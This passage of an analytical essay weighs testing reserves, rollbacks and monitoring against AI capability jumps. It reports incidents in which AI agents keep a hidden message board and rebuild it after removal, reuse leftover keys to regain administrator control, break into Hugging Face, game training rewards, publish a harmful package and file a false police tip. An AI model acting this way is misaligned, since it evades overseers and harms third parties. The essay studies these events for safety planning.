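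Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. The tip never reached investigators because the police website had marked it as spam, which Anthropic had no part in. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company ended the testing process and added a further check for future tests. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents would not have shortened the 72 days, since they usually run from discovery.

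| Case | Fault to detection | Detection to decision | Decision to containment | Containment to restored service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Hours | Hours for the stopgap, about 2 days in full | No interruption |
| Claude Fable 5 | At most 3 days from release | Within the same 3 days | Same day | 19 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 days, or almost none | 5.5 hours, or nearly 8 weeks | 10 days | Research model not restored |
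| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about 3 months | Same day | Same day | Under 6 weeks |
| False police tip | 72 days | Not published | Not published | Test ended |

The two publicly released models had the shortest detection times. Millions of people were using them and could complain, whereas almost nobody was watching the tests.

### What a rollback needs

A developer can run the earlier version on the chips freed by the withdrawn model, so a rollback may need little idle hardware if both versions use about the same compute. If the old model needs 1.5 times as much compute per answer, the freed chips can handle only two thirds of the requests. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on fallbacks with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger people. The fallback might be a previous model, ordinary software or human operators, and the contract should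 allow the developer to switch.

The earlier version also has to predate the fault, so the longer a fault goes undetected, the more progress a rollback loses. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. It went back to a snapshot from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of work. If a developer finds a fault after seven months, as Anthropic did with its fourth incident, it may need a version that is seven months old. The length of task that models can complete has recently doubled every 4.7 months, and at that pace the older version would manage tasks only about a third as long.

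Monitoring produces alerts that somebody has to read. Suppose a developer runs a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches all ten but also flags one harmless session in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 1% are real. At five minutes each, reading them takes 84 hours, which requires more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. With fewer people, reviewers will start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

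Someone also needs the authority to act on an alert, and a reason to use it. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production. They suggest setting thresholds beforehand and automating the response where people would be too slow. The threshold for stopping could be low. Suppose stopping an evaluation unnecessarily delays work by a day, and missing a real escape leads to a two-week halt like OpenAI's in August. By a rough calculation, stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is above one in 14, or about 7%, even if the developer ignores the harm to everyone else. This assumes that stopping would prevent the escape and that a lost day of testing matters as much as a lost day of training. A lost day of testing probably matters less, which would lower the threshold further.

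Governments may want that authority too. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duties exclude events during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began. The Fable 5 case suggests that an outside authority can act fast but may struggle to act narrowly.

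Emergencies also seem to cluster around weekends. The ignored June alert came on a Saturday, the outage that followed began on another Saturday, and the alert that exposed OpenAI's agents came on a Sunday. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem on a Sunday, and Anthropic received the Fable 5 directive on a Friday evening. This may be coincidence, but a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

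### What a rollback cannot undo

When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it did not undo the quarrels or rash decisions that the update's advice had already led to. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, faster than any developer acted in these cases, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

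Repairing a model's environment does not remove what the model has learned from it. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised software service in July, it removed the message board agents had been using to leave each other messages, but it did not roll back the model. Within three days the agents had set up a new board by a different method. OpenAI said it had trained these agents while the first board existed.

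Stopping a model also leaves in place whatever it has made. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator control.

Restoring a model does not undo the harm of a mistaken withdrawal, such as the 19 days customers spent without Fable 5. Developers have reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model, because they risk causing such losses, damaging their reputation and losing customers to a competitor. So far, there is little public evidence of how reluctant they would be to withdraw an established model, because Tay, Galactica, the GPT-4o update and Fable 5 had all been available for less than a week when their developers, or the government, decided to withdraw them.

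## Whether reserves help when capabilities jump

A rollback cannot reverse permanent harm, so a developer with an unexpectedly strong model depends on finding and fixing dangers before release. Spare weeks, staff and chips might help with that. They would be wasted if capability jumps were rare or if extra tests missed the danger, and some critics think that holding back a strong model makes the eventual shock worse.

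### How often capabilities jump

The clearest recent case of a jump in capabilities is Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, could turn a flaw it had found in Firefox into a working attack 1% of the time, while Mythos could do so 72% of the time. This ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, as Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to attack software.

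A jump like this on one test can come from a smaller underlying change. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 86% of the time completes about 1% of attacks. At 99% per step, it completes 74%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, Mythos is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and the evidence of a jump in finding them is weaker. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's partners had up to $100 million of free usage to search for flaws.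 In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The trend has also been hard to estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over a year, the first estimate implies tasks 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times, so a developer could plan carefully around a published trend and still be wrong by a factor of two.

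Early signs in training gave some warning, but Anthropic did not foresee how reckless early versions of the model would be. It wrote that this kind of surprise set a concerning precedent.

Forecasters did fairly well in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, with the best scores at the end of the year:

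| Benchmark | Score around the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters' largest miss was in hacking. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. These misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

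AI progress in 2026 quickly made at least one careful forecast look too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that by December models would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. The best model at the time could do tasks of about five hours. In February, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so some of the surprise may have been noise.

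By August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted. Progress varied greatly with the kind of task. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule and video was about on track, but AI was still nowhere near able to organise a wedding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that models were expected to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's suite, but the actual figure was about twenty times.

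Broader measures look much smoother, with one large acceleration rather than a series of jumps. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its general capability index have risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Other models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, again driven by reasoning models.

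Some developments have also come later than expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was speeding up software research less than its scenario had assumed, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months late. According to FutureSearch, AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts for advanced AI during 2025, then moved them earlier again in the first months of 2026.

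Judging by the record, general progress is fairly predictable a year ahead, but a particular ability can arrive several months earlier than forecast. Hacking has been among the hardest abilities to forecast, and it is one of those that developers most need to anticipate.

### The argument for slack

The case for a reserve has four premises:

1. Jumps are hard to predict.
2. A jump increases the testing a model needs.
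3. The extra tests can reveal the danger.
4. Someone can act on the result.

A reserve helps with a given jump only if the last three conditions hold for that jump. If each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the reserve is useful in about half of all jumps.

Unpredictability matters because a developer that knew a jump was coming could schedule longer tests. Some jumps would look smaller with more frequent measurement. AISI tested two snapshots of Mythos, and the later one succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before. In Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that progress is continuous by default and that good measurement can help keep it that way. But even METR, with unusually good access to Anthropic, changed its view several times on what might limit progress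 over the next year. It concluded that the risk of still faster acceleration was significant, according to Globaia.

There is good evidence that capability jumps add work for testers. Mythos reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and staff impressions. To measure the latest models, AISI had to limit how much text they could process per task, because they succeeded too often without the limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing evaluations across the field.

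A jump in capabilities also weakens the evidence a developer has from earlier models. Months of safe use of one model are a reason to trust the next if it is only slightly stronger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave this reasoning less weight than before because the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos was larger than the gaps between earlier releases.

Sometimes the danger is obvious and more tests are unnecessary. Once Mythos had broken into major operating systems and browsers, Anthropic needed time to build safeguards more than it needed another test result. A reserve made up only of evaluators would not have met that need.

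Whether extra tests reveal the danger depends on what testers are looking for. More time tends to help them find capabilities. One group of outside testers asked Mythos to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four and missed the fifth partly for lack of time, so the result was a lower bound on its ability. Anthropic also discovered late in its testing that a software error had limited models that could handle a million tokens of text to 200,000.

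More time is less reliable for finding bad behaviour. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos missed the worst behaviour, partly because the small group with access could not produce the variety of real work. Several more days of the same tests would probably have missed it too. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, signals inside the model also suggested that it considered whether it was being tested. Extra weeks of closely monitored real work would be more useful than more staged scenarios.

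Acting on test results may be the step most likely to fail. Anthropic did act on what it learned about Mythos. By the time it released Fable 5, two months after announcing Mythos, it had built and attacked a new set of hacking safeguards, which it judged extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though Apollo could draw no firm conclusion about its alignment. Inconclusive results are quite likely after a jump in capabilities, so a developer needs to decide beforehand whether it will wait if it gets one.

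The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that human researchers used to work slowly enough to leave gaps between models, which gave others time to study new abilities and strengthen their defences. Hammond expects automated research to remove those gaps and wants developers to create artificial ones. In August he extrapolated to roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a schedule made sense. At that rate, a model would have 14 successors before it had used up a two-week reserve, so developers would have to pause between steps in capability instead of adding time to each release.

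### Overhang and learning from release

An overhang is capability that developers have but have not yet released. Narayanan argues that many safety measures increase fragility because they keep a danger away completely until they fail, and society then meets the strong version without having built an "immune system" against weaker ones. He was discussing attempts to stop powerful models from spreading, but the argument also applies to any long delay in releasing a model. Cotra has a related worry that companies will use their best models almost entirely for AI research, and that the effects will reach everyone else suddenly.

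The longer the hold, the larger the step when it ends. Suppose the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and a developer normally releases a model every two months. Each release then handles tasks about 1.3 times as long as the last. A three-week delay raises that to 1.5 times, and a four-month delay to 2.4 times. If the developer pauses training instead, chips can accumulate and speed up the next steps, as they do in Gan's model, but there is no finished model being held back.

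A hold can reduce the shock if defenders get access first. When Anthropic announced Mythos, only about 1% of the flaws the model had found had been patched, so immediate general release would have exposed the rest. The surge in disclosed flaws over the following months suggests that defenders used the time, although disclosed flaws still have to be fixed. Narayanan's objection is therefore weak against a hold of a few weeks in which defenders can prepare, though it remains strong against a long, closed one.

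OpenAI has made the best-known case for releasing models early. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases models in steps, learns from how people use them and applies the lessons to the next model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if powerful AI arrived in one sudden step, developers should treat current models with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this when it held back GPT-2. It now thinks that progress is continuous and that experience with today's model is therefore the best way to make the next one safe.

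OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* that developers can learn only so much in the lab because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a model. It also wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. In STVP's *Responsible AI deployment* (2024), a talk at Stanford, a speaker concluded that releases should become smaller and more frequent as models become more capable. The GPT-4o update supports part of this argument, since the problem became clear within days of release after a trial with users had failed to reveal it.

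A contributor to The Hill replies that no one would accept such reasoning from a drug company that wanted to sell a medicine with known safety problems. The comparison is fair for known dangers but less so for unknown ones, because rare side effects of drugs also emerge only after many people take them, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug company can recall pills.

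The better reply is that OpenAI's own reasoning depends on steps being small, and a model seven months ahead of the trend is a large one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also writes that society needs time to adapt to each level of capability, and that new behaviour will become harder to predict. Both are reasons to leave gaps between releases. Altman expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility of slowing the whole field as AI comes closer to improving itself.

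Staged release provides much of the benefit of real use at a lower risk. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million sessions and the public would run 100 million sessions a day. Full release would produce 100 faulty sessions a day, while release to 1% of users would produce about one, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. This works only if someone recognises the fault, and it doesn't help if a single case is catastrophic.

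### Rivals and models behind closed doors

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and others argue that a careful developer should not fall behind careless ones. Rodriguez explains that automation could make a developer that pauses fall further behind. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If a rival had automated all of its research, a developer that paused for one month might fall several months behind.

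The risk of a rival taking the lead makes waiting harmful only if the rival is both close and considerably less careful. Suppose the leader's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, two more weeks of tests would cut that to 3%, and a rival's model has an 8% chance. If only the leading model is dangerous, waiting reduces the total risk unless it gives the rival more than a 40% chance of taking the lead. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between top models is shrinking, which makes a change of leader more likely. But Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, and if those two are about equally careful, little safety is lost when one overtakes the other.

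Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is now high enough that a developer would benefit from stopping alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree but had become less sure of his disagreement. The delays so far provide little support for Irving's view, since rivals mostly kept releasing models.

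Rodriguez also points out that a safety checkpoint near the danger level comes after the model exists, when hackers could steal it or it could try to escape. While withholding Mythos from the public, Anthropic used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work, and acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing. Testing can also be dangerous. Anthropic reports that an internal research model was among those involved in its accidental break-ins, and that the tests ran without the safeguards it gives customers.

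Releasing the model would not remove any of these dangers, because its weights would still be on a server and staff would still use it. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer release to a hold. But a hold is only a partial measure, because these dangers remain during it, and waiting also prolongs exposure to existing models. A developer can limit internal use during the hold, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does for capability research. It may also need to wait longer than expected for answers. METR's independent investigation of the break-ins will run for eight weeks under an agreement with Anthropic that the two can extend.

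### Diverted compute and false confidence

Idle chips are tempting to use, and a share set aside for safety is hard to police, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. That may well be true, but a developer can use the same argument to describe much of its capability research as safety work.

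Suppose a developer uses half its compute for capability research and keeps a tenth in reserve. If researchers borrow the reserve, their compute rises by a fifth. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress becomes about 10% faster, so the reserve adds to the unexpected capability jumps it was meant to help handle. One answer is to reserve compute for named tests and let an outside evaluator inspect the job records. Another is to keep no idle chips and agree in advance which training run will stop in an emergency, as when OpenAI's postponed run freed compute for tests in August.

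A visible reserve can also make people feel safer than they are, which resembles the risk compensation Peltzman described among drivers. Rodriguez makes a related criticism of OpenAI, which presented Astra as its most aligned model based on tests the model could often recognise.

Extra testing can reduce risk surprisingly little. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault and the tests catch half of such faults. A model that passes still has an 11% chance of being faulty. If two more weeks of testing raise the catch rate to 60%, that chance falls to 9%. If the developer then drops a restriction that would have halved the harm from a fault, the expected harm is higher than before the extra testing. To avoid this, the developer could keep its other protections until the evidence supports removing them, and publish which tests it ran in the extra time and what share of each kind of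 fault they usually catch.

### Six weeks of tests and a two-week reserve

Suppose a developer plans six weeks of tests and keeps two weeks in reserve, so it can launch at the end of week 8. If a jump in capabilities adds four weeks of tests, the developer needs ten weeks but has only eight.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the jump has introduced a serious fault that the original tests would miss, and that such a fault is equally likely to turn up in each of the four extra weeks. At the start, the chance that the model will reach week 8 with an undiscovered fault is 10%. Each further week of delay counts as a loss of 1 unit. A reversible harm, such as bad advice that people can correct, counts as a loss of 5 units for every week the faulty model is in use. An irreversible harm, such as a dangerous method that spreads within days, counts as an immediate loss of 200 units.

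With a fixed date, the developer launches in week 8, drops the remaining tests and learns of the fault from users ten weeks later. With an extendable date, it launches in week 10. With a rollback plan, it also launches in week 8 but continues testing and withdraws the model at the end of the week in which it finds the fault, on average a week and a half after launch.

| Plan | Launch | Average loss, reversible harm | Average loss, irreversible harm |
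|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Week 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Extendable date | Week 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Release with rollback | Week 8 | 0.75 | 20 |

Rollback is the best plan for the reversible harm, unless customers would lose more than 12.5 units when the model is withdrawn. Rollback is no better than the fixed date for the irreversible harm, because the damage happens before the tests finish. Extending the date is worthwhile whenever an irreversible harm would exceed 20 units.

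Without a reserve, a developer with a fixed date would launch in week 6, and the fault would cause a loss of 10 units if the harm is reversible and 40 if it is irreversible. The reserve halves both losses, but it delays every model by two weeks, including those without a jump. If the delay is counted as a loss of 2 units per model, the reserve reduces total losses under a fixed date when more than 40% of models have a jump with a risk of reversible harm, or when more than 10% have one with a risk of irreversible harm.

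A developer that can move its launch date may not need the two-week reserve. It could plan to launch in week 6 and extend to week 10 only after a jump, provided its evaluators were free to stay on. If the extra tests can run in parallel, a developer with spare staff could instead add a second team, finish all four weeks of extra tests within the two-week reserve, and launch in week 8.

### When slack helps, does nothing or does harm

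Slack is most useful when the possible harm is hard to undo, the missing tests can still distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and someone outside the launch team can move the date. The tests don't have to be very good. In the example, even if the extra tests caught only half of the faults, extending the date would prevent 10 units of irreversible harm, compared with a loss of 2 units from the delay.

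Extra testing time does not help if the tests are already at their limit and nobody can build better ones, or if the developer will launch regardless of the results. It is also unnecessary if the schedule already allows for the jump in capabilities. If a hosted model has a reversible fault, a quick and well-rehearsed rollback can help more than another two weeks of testing.

A reserve does harm when it changes how the developer uses the rest of its time and compute. Borrowing chips from the reserve can bring the next jump sooner, and confidence in the reserve can lead managers to remove other safeguards. Delaying a model's release for a long time is most dangerous if the model is poorly secured and heavily used internally, defenders have no access to it, and a less careful rival is close behind.
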